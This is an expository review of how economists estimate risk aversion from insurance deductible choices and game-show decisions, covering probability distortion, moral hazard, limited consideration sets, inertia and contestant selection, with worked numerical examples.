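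When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households did not distort the probability of a claim (Ω(μ) = μ), they estimated the coefficient of risk aversion, r, at 0.0129. Without that assumption, r fell to about 0.0006. The households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%.

An example shows how much of the aversion comes from each source. A household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay a $200 premium for a policy with a $1,000 deductible. Lowering the deductible to $500 would save it $25 on average. The household would pay about $35 for this change with the estimated r alone, about $56 with the distortion alone, and about $75 with both.

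Distortion also helps explain why households' willingness to pay for a lower deductible rises less steeply with their risk than expected utility implies. In the model without distortion, a household with a 2% risk would pay only about a quarter as much for the lower deductible as one with a 10% risk. With distortion, it would pay more than half as much, which fits the choices better.

The same pattern counts against a theory of loss aversion by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each outcome with what they expected and feel shortfalls more keenly than gains. For deductibles, the theory implies

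Ω(μ) = μ + Λμ(1 − μ)

where Λ measures the strength of loss aversion. To turn a 2% chance into 8%, Λ must be about 3.2. But then a 10% chance would get a weight of 39%, when the estimate is 16%. Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that loss aversion of this kind cannot explain the choices by itself, though it may contribute.

Their estimates are strong evidence against expected utility with correct beliefs, but a poor guide to the size of r. The distortion changed little across versions of the model, but r changed a lot. It rose to about 0.0015 when the researchers let households differ in unrecorded ways, and to 0.002 when they assumed that every claim was for a loss of $750. With CRRA utility, it fell to around 0.00001. The estimated noise is also so large that simulated households picked the deductible the model ranks highest only about half the time. These data also can't show whether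 households misjudge their risks or know them and overweight them. A model in which households overlook some of the deductibles may explain the same choices.

### When cover changes behavior

Both deductible studies assume no moral hazard, meaning that a household's cover does not affect its claims. Insurers do not make this assumption. As economists at the New York Fed explain on Liberty Street Economics (2026), full cover would be best in theory if insurers could see how well homeowners protect and maintain their property. Because they cannot, insurers leave part of each loss with the customer.

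If a low deductible makes drivers careless or leads them to report dents they would otherwise have paid for themselves, some of the extra claims come from the policy rather than the kind of person who buys it. This effect seems small in car insurance. About 99% of the claims from Cohen and Einav's low-deductible customers also exceeded the regular deductible, so most of those customers would have had reason to file under either policy. Low deductibles also seem unlikely to make drivers careless, since fewer than one in five of the colleagues Cohen and Einav asked knew their own car deductible, and people can hardly adjust their driving to a number they don't know. When Barseghyan and colleagues re-estimated claim rates without the households that had deductibles of $1,000 or more, the predictions barely changed.

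Health insurance is different because people use more care when it costs them less. Someone who chooses generous cover may expect to be ill, dislike risk, or plan to see the doctor more often once visits are cheap. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on moral hazard in health insurance*, separated these motives using records from Alcoa, an American aluminum producer. In 2004 Alcoa began to introduce health plans with higher deductibles, but it could move unionized workers to them only when their union's contract expired. The contracts of the 28 unions in the sample expired at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had moved with workers who were still waiting.

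The new plans would have raised the average share of medical bills that workers paid themselves from about 13% to 28% if spending had stayed the same. Spending fell, however, by $591 a year per worker in one specification and by 11% to 17% in others. To connect this response to the choice of plan, Einav and colleagues use a model in which a worker's annual medical spending is

m = h + ω(1 − c)

Here h is what the worker would spend on care without insurance, c is the share of the bill the worker pays, and ω is the extra spending that free care would bring. Suppose a worker's average spending falls from $5,000 to $4,400 when c rises from 10% to 30%. Then ω is $600 divided by 0.2, or $3,000, and h averages $2,300. Once the researcher knows ω and the distribution of h, r is the only unknown left to explain which plan the worker picks. Few real workers have a long enough record for this calculation,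 so Einav and colleagues assume particular distributions for all three quantities across workers, much as Cohen and Einav did for two.

They examined the choice between a plan with no deductible and one with a $3,000 family deductible. The extra spending workers expected under better cover affected this choice about as much as how ill they expected to be, and considerably more than their risk aversion. Choosing generous cover is therefore weak evidence of caution in this setting. In their survey of field studies, Barseghyan and colleagues treat health insurance only briefly because they think estimating risk preferences from it is especially challenging.

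Einav and colleagues also assumed, as insurance researchers usually do, that their subjects judged their own risks correctly. They left 2005 and 2006 out of their model of plan choice, even though most of the moves to new plans happened then or later. Few workers already on the new plans switched after Alcoa sharply raised the price of the most generous ones, and by 2006 some were choosing plans that were worse than another option no matter what happened. In a model of risk, this inertia would have counted as a preference.

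### Prices and advice from the seller

A seller who can guess customers' preferences creates a further problem. Suppose an insurer charges cautious customers $80 for a lower deductible and relaxed customers $40. If the cautious customers buy and the relaxed ones refuse, the records will contain more purchases at the higher price. A researcher who treats the two groups as alike will find that demand rises with price, which no value of r can explain. To avoid this, researchers look for price differences unrelated to customers' attitudes to risk.

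The changes in the Israeli company's cap are a good example, because the company applied the same cap to everyone at any given time. Cohen and Einav found no visible difference between customers who joined just before a change and those who joined just after. At Alcoa, the expiry dates of union contracts served the same purpose.

Barseghyan and colleagues relied on regulated prices. A state commissioner had to approve the insurer's pricing plan, and the insurer could not depart from it for individual customers. Under the plan, the insurer multiplied each household's base price by a factor that depended only on the deductible, then added a fixed fee. Base prices varied partly with location and discount programs, which may have little to do with attitudes to risk. The characteristics that the model allows to influence risk preferences explain only 16% of the variation in collision premiums.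 Regulation can stop an insurer from charging cautious people more, but the evidence is still weaker than an experiment because cautious people can move to places with better fire protection, where home insurance may cost less.

More recent work questions how far customers choose their own cover. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* (Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder, 2025) investigates why homeowners often insure their houses for less than the cost of rebuilding them. Rich and poor homeowners were both underinsured, and those with extra risks that the insurer had not priced in did not buy more cover, although adverse selection predicts that they would. Having a mortgage also made little difference, so homeowners do not seem to be deliberately leaving the risk to their lenders. These findings make it harder to conclude from a standard model that underinsured homeowners do not mind risk.

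The amount of cover customers had relative to rebuilding costs did vary widely between insurers. Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder think that homeowners rely on their insurer's estimate of those costs, though the evidence they give for this is anecdotal. Their study concerns the upper limit on cover, not the deductible, so it does not directly contradict the earlier estimates of r. But together with the Israeli sales staff's growing preference for the regular deductible, it suggests that an r estimated from one company's records may partly measure what the company told its customers.

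## Game shows: known odds, unusual contestants

Game shows appeal to some economists because the stakes are large and the options and odds can be clear to everyone watching, though in the earliest game-show studies the odds were less clear than they looked. The average prize on the Dutch edition of *Deal or No Deal* is about €400,000, whereas laboratory experiments seldom offer more than a month's income.

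### Odds that contestants must judge

On the American show *Card Sharks*, contestants bet on whether the next card will be higher or lower than the last. In a 1993 study described by Barseghyan and colleagues, Robert Gertner assumed CARA utility and estimated a lower bound on the average r in two ways. In the final round, contestants must bet at least half their money. Gertner treated those who bet everything as risk-neutral and those who bet the minimum as wanting to bet exactly that, although some would probably have preferred to bet less. This gave a bound of 0.000310 per dollar. He also compared the distribution of winnings from bets in all rounds with the distribution for a risk-neutral player, and found that a person with an r of 0.0000711 would be indifferent between the two.

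These bounds imply very different bets. A CARA contestant with a chance p of guessing right would ideally bet

b = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2r)

If p is 75%, the best bet is about $1,770 at the higher r and $7,730 at the lower one. Gertner also found that bets increased with money won in the current round but not with money won earlier. Expected utility can't explain this, since a dollar is worth the same whichever round it came from.

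In the last round of *Jeopardy!*, contestants bet on their own ability to answer a question, and nobody can calculate that chance from the rules. Metrick (1995), in *A Natural Experiment in "Jeopardy!"*, studied leaders so far ahead that a small enough bet guaranteed them the win. The formula above also works in reverse, so a contestant who bets b must think the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2rb))

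At an r of 0.000066, a $1,000 bet implies a 53% chance of answering correctly, and a $5,000 bet implies a 66% chance. Metrick chose this r because the chances it implies best matched how often contestants answered correctly at different bet sizes. The estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The method works only if contestants judge their chances correctly on average. Overconfident contestants bet more than their accuracy justifies, and Bombardini and Trebbi (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, note that Metrick recognized this could easily be mistaken for risk neutrality. Some bets may have little to do with risk. Michael Jetter and Jay Walker, as quoted by The Jeopardy! Fan, examined 12,596 *Jeopardy!* wagers on clues with a dollar value. More than half were within $500 of that value, even though contestants could have bet $5,914 on average.

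### One set of choices, three coefficients

On the Dutch show *Lingo*, pairs of contestants guess five-letter words to reach a final of up to five rounds. Before each round, a pair can take its money home or play on. A pair that plays on doubles its money if it survives the round and loses all of it otherwise, though a losing pair may return the next day unless this was its third final. Beetsma and Schotman (2001) found substantial risk aversion among these contestants in *Measuring Risk Attitudes in a Natural Experiment*, but their estimate of the CRRA coefficient depended heavily on how much wealth they assumed a pair already had.

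A pair with wealth w and winnings x is indifferent between stopping and playing on if its chance of survival is

p = [u(w + x) − u(w)]/[u(w + 2x) − u(w)]

With Beetsma and Schotman's estimates, this formula gives the following chances:

| Assumed wealth (guilders) | CRRA coefficient | Chance needed to risk 1,000 | Chance needed to risk 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 67% | 67% |
| 50,000 | 6.99 | 53% | 71% |
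| 100,000 | 13.08 | 53% | 71% |

The coefficient rises about thirtyfold from top to bottom, yet the last two rows predict nearly identical choices. Dividing each of those coefficients by its assumed wealth gives an r of 0.00013 or 0.00014 per guilder. A CRRA coefficient from a game show therefore means little without the wealth figure behind it. (A researcher studying an AI agent would face a similar choice between the agent's budget and its principal's wealth.)

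*Risico-aversie in Lingo!* (1999), Beetsma and Schotman's Dutch summary of the research, describes a pair in its third final with 7,200 guilders and a 60% chance of surviving another round. Playing on is worth 8,640 guilders on average, but all three rows of the table predict that the pair will stop.

Pairs also seemed to overestimate their chances of winning. When Beetsma and Schotman allowed for this, they found that pairs acted as if a 60% chance were more than 85%. Because such optimistic pairs still sometimes stopped, the estimate of their risk aversion rose. With wealth of 50,000 guilders, a pair had to believe it had an 88% chance of winning before it would risk 8,000 guilders, up from 72% without the adjustment. Contestants may also play on because they enjoy the game or hope to return to television, so the simpler estimates of risk aversion may be too low.

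### *Deal or No Deal* and the next offer

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Risk aversion in game shows*, write that contestants' opinions of their own skill confound estimates of risk aversion in some of these shows. *Deal or No Deal* avoids this problem because it requires almost no skill. In the Dutch edition, 26 briefcases contain prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. The contestant picks one case, leaves it closed, and opens six others, which removes their prizes from the game. A "banker" then offers a sure sum for the contestant's own case. The contestant can say "Deal" and end the game, or say "No Deal" and open more cases before a new offer. The game lasts up to nine rounds. In the ninth, only two cases are left, so the contestant chooses between a sure sum and an equal chance of either remaining prize.

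In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants: 51 in the Netherlands, 47 in Germany and 53 in the United States. Average prizes were about €25,000 in Germany and €100,000 in the United States. They excluded editions in which the banker knows what is in the contestant's case, such as the Italian one. Bombardini and Trebbi found that offers in Italy tended to be higher when that case held a larger prize, so contestants there could learn something about the odds from the offer.

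Before the last round, a contestant who refuses an offer can expect another one. To estimate risk aversion, the researcher therefore needs to know what contestants expect the banker to do. Offers usually start below 10% of the average remaining prize and climb toward 100%. If bₜ is the offer in round t as a share of that average, Post and colleagues predict the next share with

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + (1 − bₜ)k^(9−t)

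where k measures how fast offers approach the average. Their estimate of k is 0.832 for the Netherlands and between 0.735 and 0.815 for the other series. This simple rule accounts for about 96% of the variation in the sums offered, and anyone who has watched a few episodes could learn roughly what to expect.

Frank, a Dutch contestant, reached round 6 with prizes of €0.50, €10, €20, €10,000 and €500,000 still in play. Their average was €102,006, and the banker offered €75,000, or 74% of it. Frank refused, so he had to open one more case before the next offer, which by the formula would be about 89% of the new average. The case had a 20% chance of holding the €500,000, which would reduce the next offer to about €2,200. Otherwise the offer would be between €111,000 and €113,000.

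That refusal sets an upper limit on his r, but the limit depends on what he was comparing the offer with:

| Alternative to €75,000 | Average value | Upper limit on r per euro |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five remaining prizes | €102,006 | 0.0000016 |
| The next offer | €90,554 | 0.0000127 |

The next offer is worth less on average than the prizes but is much less risky, so a fairly cautious person might wait for it. A researcher who ignored later offers would set the limit eight times too low and make Frank look bolder than his choice implies. If Frank planned more than one round ahead, the limit would be at least as high as in the second row, since he could always accept the next offer when it came.

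Post and colleagues assume that contestants look one round ahead. The host tends to talk about the next offer, and contestants often say they will play just one more round. Assuming that contestants plan to the end of the game did not materially change the estimates, but a model in which they consider only the remaining prizes fitted relatively poorly.

### What the contestants' choices imply

Because the prizes range from cents to millions, Post and colleagues use a more flexible utility function than CARA or CRRA:

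u(x) = [1 − exp(−α(W + x)^(1−β))]/α

The function becomes CARA when β is zero and approaches CRRA as α approaches zero. They estimate the contestant's initial wealth, W, instead of assuming it, and allow more noise in harder choices, where the possible outcomes differ more in utility.

For the Netherlands, W is estimated at €75,203, about three years of a typical household's income and much less than lifetime wealth. The fitted curve implies that a contestant would value a coin flip between €10,000 and nothing at 95% of its average. This share falls to 64% for a €100,000 prize and 14% for €1 million. The last figure implies that a contestant would accept a sure €71,000 in place of the coin flip for €1 million. Post and colleagues find this implausible, though nearly everyone might prefer a sure €100,000 to that coin flip. The model also predicts that both lucky and unlucky contestants will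 stop earlier than they do. In Germany, it did not fit significantly better than a model that assumes everyone is risk-neutral.

The model does not explain Frank's later choices. In round 7 he opened the €500,000 case, and the offer fell to €2,400, which he refused. He then refused €3,500, although his three remaining prizes averaged only €3,343. In the last round he turned down €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. With CARA utility, that last refusal requires an r below −0.000082, so Frank was now risk-loving. Good luck can have a similar effect. A German contestant, Susanne, reached the last round with prizes of €100,000 and €150,000 and refused an offer of €125,000, exactly their average, which no risk-averse person would do.

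To test for a general pattern, Post and colleagues compared each contestant with others in the same round. They classed a contestant as unlucky if the average remaining prize would still be in the bottom third after the smallest prize disappeared, and as lucky if it would still be in the top third after the largest disappeared. From round 2 onward, contestants accepted these shares of offers:

| Group | Unlucky | Neither | Lucky |
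|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

The unlucky contestants turned down more offers even though the banker was more generous to them. The smaller sums they were playing for don't seem to explain this. If people were less cautious when less was at stake, the lucky contestants, who were playing for the most, should have been the most cautious, and they weren't.

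Post and colleagues propose a version of prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. An outcome x is worth (x − R)^a if it is above the reference point R, and −λ(R − x)^a if it is below. Losses count for more than equal gains because λ is above 1, and a is usually below 1, so people are risk-averse among gains but risk-loving among losses. In their version, R adjusts slowly, so someone who recently hoped for €500,000 still experiences €10,000 as a loss.

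Their example is a coin flip between €25,000 and €75,000, with standard laboratory values for λ and a. A researcher who assumed CARA would infer a different r for each reference point:

| Situation | Reference point | Sure sum of equal value | Implied r per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | €50,000 | €44,169 | 0.000019 |
| After good luck | €25,000 | €47,745 | 0.000007 |
| After bad luck | €75,000 | €52,255 | −0.000007 |

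The same preferences produce all three values. If AI agents react similarly to earlier results, estimating an agent's r from a single decision would require knowing what had already happened in that task.

Prospect theory correctly predicts 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility. The improvement is smaller in Germany, from 85% to 89%, and in the United States, from 89% to 91%. Prospect theory also has two more free parameters. Post and colleagues accept that an unusual utility function, one that is risk-loving in places and depends on earlier outcomes, might do as well.

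Bombardini and Trebbi find more support for expected utility. They estimate an average CRRA coefficient of about one for Italian contestants, who seemed almost risk-neutral over small sums and risk-averse over large ones. When the stakes were substantial, rival theories fitted no better than expected utility. The disagreement is hard to settle with data from a single edition of the show, because opening a case with a large prize is bad luck and also lowers the stakes. Researchers need games that start with different prizes to separate the effect of bad luck from the effect of lower stakes.

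### Moving the game to a classroom

Post and colleagues ran two such games at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, each with 40 students, a host and a live audience. The students played for real money, using the prize sequences from Dutch episodes. The researchers divided all the sums by 10,000 in one experiment, for an average prize of about €40, and by 1,000 in the other, for an average of about €400.

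Students playing for larger prizes were about as cautious as those playing for smaller ones. In both experiments they stopped at round 6.9 on average, and the best offers they rejected averaged 82.4% and 82.5% of the remaining prizes. Luck affected their choices much more than the size of the stakes did. In the lower-stakes game, unlucky students accepted 3% of offers, lucky students 19% and the rest 21%, so good luck had only a slight effect there.

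The choices barely changed between the two games, so the estimate of r fell as the prizes grew. A CARA utility function fitted to both games gave an r of 0.019 per euro when the average prize was €40 and 0.002 when it was €400. For the German show, where the average prize was about €25,000, the same model gave 0.000016. Researchers could get almost any r by changing the size of the prizes. This is strong evidence against a fixed risk aversion per euro, at least within a game where people judge a sum against the others on the board.

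### Who gets on the show, and who stays

Game-show contestants are an unusual group, just as a new insurer's customers may be. Producers of the American show picked people partly for their looks and personality. In the Netherlands, the sponsoring lottery invited its players to apply for seats, gave out tickets at random, and chose the contestant through a quiz. But just before the last question, the two remaining candidates could leave with a prize worth at least €20,000. More cautious candidates were probably more likely to take it, which would make the contestants bolder than average.

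Bombardini and Trebbi learned from interviews with the people behind the Italian show that producers had turned away applicants who seemed rich. They also learned that the first season's contestants were recruited through associations and cultural groups, before anyone could apply. Comparing that season with later ones can show whether applicants take more risks than people the producers approached, but not whether either group resembles Italians who would never go on television.

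Selection can also hide differences between groups. Leeds and Leeds (2024), in *I'll Take Gender Differences for $400*, found that women on *Jeopardy!* were no more risk-averse than men, but cautious women may be less likely to apply. Van Dolder (2014), in *Game Shows, Gambles, and Economic Behavior*, argues that some selection occurs in almost every field or laboratory setting, and that contestants on the shows he studied were closer to a cross-section of the public than students are. This is a fair defense of using game shows, but it does not correct the estimates for selection.

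The three-country comparison and the classroom games are more useful for estimating the effect of luck than the average level of r. Chance decides which cases hold the large prizes, so lucky and unlucky contestants should start out alike, even if the group as a whole is unusual. The effect also appears in all three countries, where contestants were chosen in different ways. The average level of r is harder to estimate because Dutch contestants accepted offers averaging 76% of the mean remaining prize, against about 91% in the other two countries, and differences in stakes, wealth, culture or selection could each explain the gap. The classroom games hold the population constant, but their players were students who had volunteered for experiments.

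In two experiments, Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder (2016, *Risky Choice in the Limelight*) found that people were more risk-averse in the limelight than when they were anonymous, while earlier luck influenced choices similarly in both conditions. Estimates of risk aversion from television may therefore be too high for decisions made in private. If bold people are more likely to apply to game shows, that lowers the estimates, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

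Another problem is that cautious contestants leave the game first. Suppose half the contestants are cautious and accept 60% of offers, while the other half are bold and accept 20%. After one offer, two-thirds of those still playing are bold, and after two offers 80% are, although nobody's attitude to risk has changed. Of the 51 Dutch contestants, 23 reached round 6 and only two reached round 9. The coin flips in the last round are the easiest choices to interpret, but they come from people who had refused every earlier offer. Metrick found a similar effect on *Jeopardy!*, where betting improved as weaker players dropped out.

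Post and colleagues assume that all contestants in an edition have the same preferences, so their model does not correct for cautious players leaving earlier. Those departures could distort their comparison of lucky and unlucky contestants in later rounds. But no Dutch contestant accepted an offer before round 3, so all 51 were still playing in that round. Two of the 17 unlucky contestants accepted an offer then, compared with one of the 17 lucky contestants and seven of the other 17. Earlier departures cannot explain that difference, though it rests on only ten acceptances.

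## When the researcher cannot see the options considered

A contestant on *Deal or No Deal* has two options, and the host names both. An insurer may offer five deductibles, but a customer may hear about only two or three of them. The options the customer weighs make up the consideration set, which insurers' records almost never contain.

Suppose a household has a 4% chance of a claim and its insurer sells three deductibles. The $500 deductible costs $50 a year more than the $1,000 one, and the $250 deductible costs another $65. The household chooses the $500 deductible. If it weighed all three, it is paying $50 to save $20 on average, which under CARA requires an r of at least 0.0013. Someone that cautious would refuse a coin flip that risked $550, whatever the prize. But if the household never looked at the $1,000 deductible, it may not mind risk at all. We can then infer only that r is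 below 0.0056, the level at which the $250 deductible would be worth its price.

Overlooked options can also make a household look less risk averse than it is. If this household never saw the $250 deductible, its r could be far above 0.0056, and a researcher who assumes it saw every option will underestimate r. The direction of the error depends on which options people miss. A sales agent may quote only some deductibles, a family without savings may rule out the $1,000 one, and a family on a tight budget may skip the expensive policies. An AI agent that stops searching after three fares would create the same problem.

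### When cautious people see different options

The problem would be easier if everyone were equally likely to miss an option. Suppose half of all households, cautious and bold alike, never hear of the $1,000 deductible. As its price falls further below that of the $500 deductible, more households prefer it and its share of sales rises. Once the gap is so large that everyone who has heard of it chooses it, its share levels off at 50%. The researcher then knows that half the households considered it, and can double its share at each price to recover the distribution of r.

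This correction fails if attention depends on risk aversion. Suppose the gap grows enough to win over households with an r between 0.001 and 0.002, and the share taking the $1,000 deductible rises by five percentage points. This could happen because 5% of households have an r in that range and all of them considered the deductible, or because 20% do and only a quarter of them considered it. The sales records would be identical in both cases, so for each range of r, the researcher cannot separate the share of households in the range from the share of those households that considered the deductible.

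Which options a customer considers may depend on how cautious the customer is. An insurance agent who senses that a customer is nervous may quote only low deductibles, and a customer who dislikes risk may skip the high ones without working out what they would save.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) reviews how economists usually deal with not knowing which options people considered. Most assume that everyone considers the whole menu, or a part of it that the researcher knows. Some find separate evidence of what people saw, such as web-browsing records or surveys of brand awareness. Others look for something that affects attention but not taste. For example, a study of computer sales assumed that advertising made buyers aware of a model without changing how much they liked it. Insurance records seldom contain anything comparable.

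### Assuming only a minimum number of options

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, that each household considers at least some minimum number of options. They leave open which ones, and allow any relationship between a household's consideration set and its r. The three-deductible menu above shows how much a researcher can still learn. At those prices, a household would rank the deductibles as follows:

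| r | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0013 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| 0.0013 to 0.0022 | $500 | $1,000 | $250 |
| 0.0022 to 0.0056 | $500 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Above 0.0056 | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |

Suppose every household considers at least two of the three options. Then no household will take its worst option, because it always considers a better one. Anyone who buys the $250 deductible must therefore have an r above 0.0022. If 20% of households buy it, at least 20% have an r above 0.0022.

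The general version of this inequality is

Pr(d ∈ K | x) ≤ P(D* ∩ K ≠ ∅)

Here d is the option the household chose, x is the household's prices and claim risk, and K is any group of options. D* contains every option the household might choose, given its r and the minimum size of its consideration set. If the menu has n options and the minimum is κ, D* is the household's n − κ + 1 favorite options. The left side is the share of households in the records that chose something in K. The right side is the share that might have chosen something in K, which the researcher calculates from a proposed distribution of r. Every household that chose something in K is also one that might have, so the left side cannot be larger than the right.

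The researcher tries many distributions of r and rejects any that violates the inequality for some menu and some K. Only groups with fewer than κ options need checking, because a group of κ or more always includes one of the household's n − κ + 1 favorites. A theorem by Zvi Artstein guarantees that for any distribution that passes every check, some pattern of consideration sets would produce exactly the choices in the data.

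Not knowing which options people considered can greatly widen the range of risk aversion consistent with their choices. Suppose 20% of households take the $250 deductible, 70% the $500 and 10% the $1,000, and nobody is risk-loving. If all of them considered the whole menu, their average r is at least 0.0020. If we know only that each considered at least two options, the average could be as low as 0.0004.

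### Mild risk aversion is possible

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 households that bought collision cover from a large American insurer between 1998 and 2007. They used each household's first purchase, since people may renew a policy without thinking. Households could choose from five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000. The researchers assumed that every household considered at least three of them, the highest minimum that fits the data. They also assumed that households knew their own claim risk, and that r was unrelated to that risk and to prices and followed a flexible distribution between zero and 0.03.

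For comparison, they estimated two models that specify how consideration sets form. The last column converts average r into the most a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000:

| Assumption about consideration sets | Average r | Most the household would pay |
|---|---|---|
| At least three deductibles | 0.00105 to 0.00347 | $162 to $407 |
| Every set of a given size equally likely | 0.00167 to 0.00170 | $215 to $217 |
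| Each deductible has its own chance of inclusion | 0.00260 to 0.00264 | $311 to $316 |

The narrow ranges in the last two rows come almost entirely from the extra assumptions. The data reject the model in the middle row, and the purchase records don't directly confirm the model in the last row.

Barseghyan and colleagues emphasize the bottom of the wide range, where expected utility with fairly low risk aversion explains the choices and at least a quarter of households could be effectively risk-neutral. But the top of the range is higher than the 0.0031 that Cohen and Einav estimated with CARA, so the data are consistent with mild risk aversion without showing that it is the right explanation. Even the bottom is mild only by the standards of insurance studies, since an r of 0.00105 is a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 105 for a household with $100,000 of wealth.

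The lower limit also depends on how much randomness the model allows. Adding noise to utility barely changes the limit if the noise is a tenth of the typical price difference between neighboring deductibles. If the noise is half that difference, the range includes a population in which everyone is risk-neutral.

The evidence that households overlooked options is stronger. For the model to fit, at least 76% of households must have missed one or more deductibles, and at least 11% must have missed two. These figures require the extra assumption that the size of a household's consideration set is unrelated to its r. The $200 deductible is the clearest sign. This insurer charged as much to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100, so a household that thinks the first $50 of extra cover is worth the price should also buy the next $100 for the same amount. Almost nobody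 who sees the whole menu should stop at $200, yet 15.2% of households did, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

Overlooked options explain this easily, since a household need only have missed whichever of the two better options it would have preferred. Ordinary random error does not explain it, because if households saw all five deductibles and made independent mistakes, those two options would together outsell the $200 one. In 3% of the comparisons between groups of households, one group also bought fewer high deductibles than another with lower prices and higher claim risk, which is the reverse of what should happen if households compared the whole menu.

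The method cannot narrow the range for r at all if households may consider just one option, so the researcher has to rule this out or cap the share of households that do it. Long menus are also difficult. In simulations with 101 deductibles, the range for r was much wider when the researcher assumed that households considered at least 10 of them than when the assumed minimum was 90.

### Modeling attention to get a single answer

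*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) makes stronger assumptions in order to obtain a single distribution of r. Its method relies on the natural order of deductibles. For any two deductibles, a household switches from the riskier to the safer at only one value of r, which the researcher can calculate from the prices and the claim risk. Economists call the existence of this single switching point the single crossing property.

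When prices change, these switching points move, and the households that change their choice are the ones with an r at a switching point. With more than two options, the researcher has to separate groups of households that switch at different points. In the three-deductible example, a household choosing between $1,000 and $500 switches at an r of 0.0013. One that did not consider the $500 deductible, and is choosing between $1,000 and $250, switches at 0.0022. If the insurer raises all its premiums in proportion, the $1,000 deductible gains customers from both groups, but the records show only the total. The researcher therefore starts with prices so high that the upper switching point is beyond any household's r, so only one group can switch. Sales of the lowest deductible help establish the groups' relative sizes, and the researcher can then work down through the rest of the distribution.

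This gives a single answer under the following conditions:

- Price differences between households are unrelated to their risk aversion.
- Prices vary enough to move the switching point between the two riskiest options across the whole range of r.
- Some households consider those two options together.
- Anyone who prefers the riskiest option to a safer one also prefers it to everything safer still.
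- Whether a household considers an option depends on neither its r nor the prices.

The last condition rules out the hard case, but Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle show that a researcher can relax it in particular ways. For instance, attention can change abruptly at some unknown value of r, or shift steadily from riskier to safer options as r rises. If each option's price varies independently of the others, attention can depend on r in almost any way, provided that everyone considers at least two options. Insurance prices rarely vary independently, because insurers typically calculate all of a household's premiums from one base price.

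Barseghyan and colleagues also offer a test of whether people consider every option. A household with a 4% claim risk and a $50 price gap between the $1,000 and $500 deductibles switches from one to the other at an r of 0.0013, as does a household with an 8% risk and a $94 gap. If the two groups have the same distribution of r, see every option, and have no better choice among the lower deductibles near that point, the same share of each should take the $1,000 deductible. A difference means that some households overlooked an option, or that the researcher has the wrong model of utility or beliefs.

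Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle estimated the model with 7,736 households from the same insurer, giving each deductible its own fixed probability of consideration. They estimated that every household considered the $1,000 deductible and 92% considered the $500 one, but far fewer considered the rest. Under the model, $250 would have been the most common choice if households had considered the whole menu. When the researchers assumed nearly complete attention, average r fell from 0.0037 to 0.0025, and the most a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000 fell from $431 to $300. Assuming that households consider every option therefore makes them look less risk-averse than they are here, the opposite of its effect for the household that never saw the $1,000 deductible.

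The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The bottom of the wide range is possible only if many buyers of low deductibles overlooked the high ones. The fitted model instead implies that buyers of high deductibles overlooked the low ones. Purchase records alone can't rule out either possibility, and the fitted model arrives at the second through its assumptions about how attention works. The model closely matches the overall share of buyers choosing each deductible, but this is weak support because it has a separate attention probability for every deductible. The same probabilities also match the choices of groups with very different prices and claim risks, which is stronger support.

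A version of the model in which attention depends on caution gave similar results. A risk-neutral household considered each of the safer deductibles about 15% less often than an extremely risk-averse one (confidence interval 2% to 21%). This is some evidence for the hard case, though the model allowed only one simple form of dependence.

### Keeping last year's plan

Someone who lets a policy renew automatically may have considered only one option. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied a large firm that overhauled its health plans and made employees choose again. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had, even though prices had changed. If employees with similar health and preferences respond much less to prices when they can keep their plan by default than when they have to choose, the difference measures inertia.

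Handel estimated that inertia cost about $2,032 per employee. As at Alcoa, a model of risk that ignored inertia would count it as a preference. If the price of a generous plan rises by $1,000 and an employee stays in it, the model will treat the employee as willing to pay $1,000 more for protection. If the employee had started in a plan with a high deductible, the same inertia could look like a taste for risk. To avoid this, Handel estimated inertia together with risk preferences and health risk. Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to one firm. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates the cost of inertia on California's public insurance exchange at 44% of the average premium.

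People who are made to choose may still misunderstand their options. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, point out that research on adverse selection in health insurance typically assumes informed, active buyers. An employee may avoid a high-deductible plan because they wrongly believe it covers fewer doctors, but a standard model will count that decision as risk aversion.

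In a separate 2015 paper, Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad surveyed employees about what they knew and linked the answers to their plan choices and medical claims. Estimated risk aversion fell once the model included these measures of information. The survey provides more direct evidence than purchase records can, because the researchers did not have to infer confusion from the same choices they used to estimate r. However, people often learn about a plan because they already want it, so a link between knowledge and choice does not show that the knowledge caused the choice.

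### Distorted odds or overlooked options

Researchers have two competing explanations for deductible choices, which depend on what they assumed about households. The 2013 study of three deductibles assumed that households saw every option, and found that they acted as if a 5% chance of a claim were about 11%. The minimum-size paper explains choices at the same insurer without distorted odds, by assuming that households judged the odds correctly but might not have considered every deductible.

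For some risks, the two explanations make almost the same prediction. Barseghyan and colleagues calculate that the 2013 estimates imply a household would pay about $191 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The bottom of their own range implies $162. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need choices for which the two explanations make different predictions.

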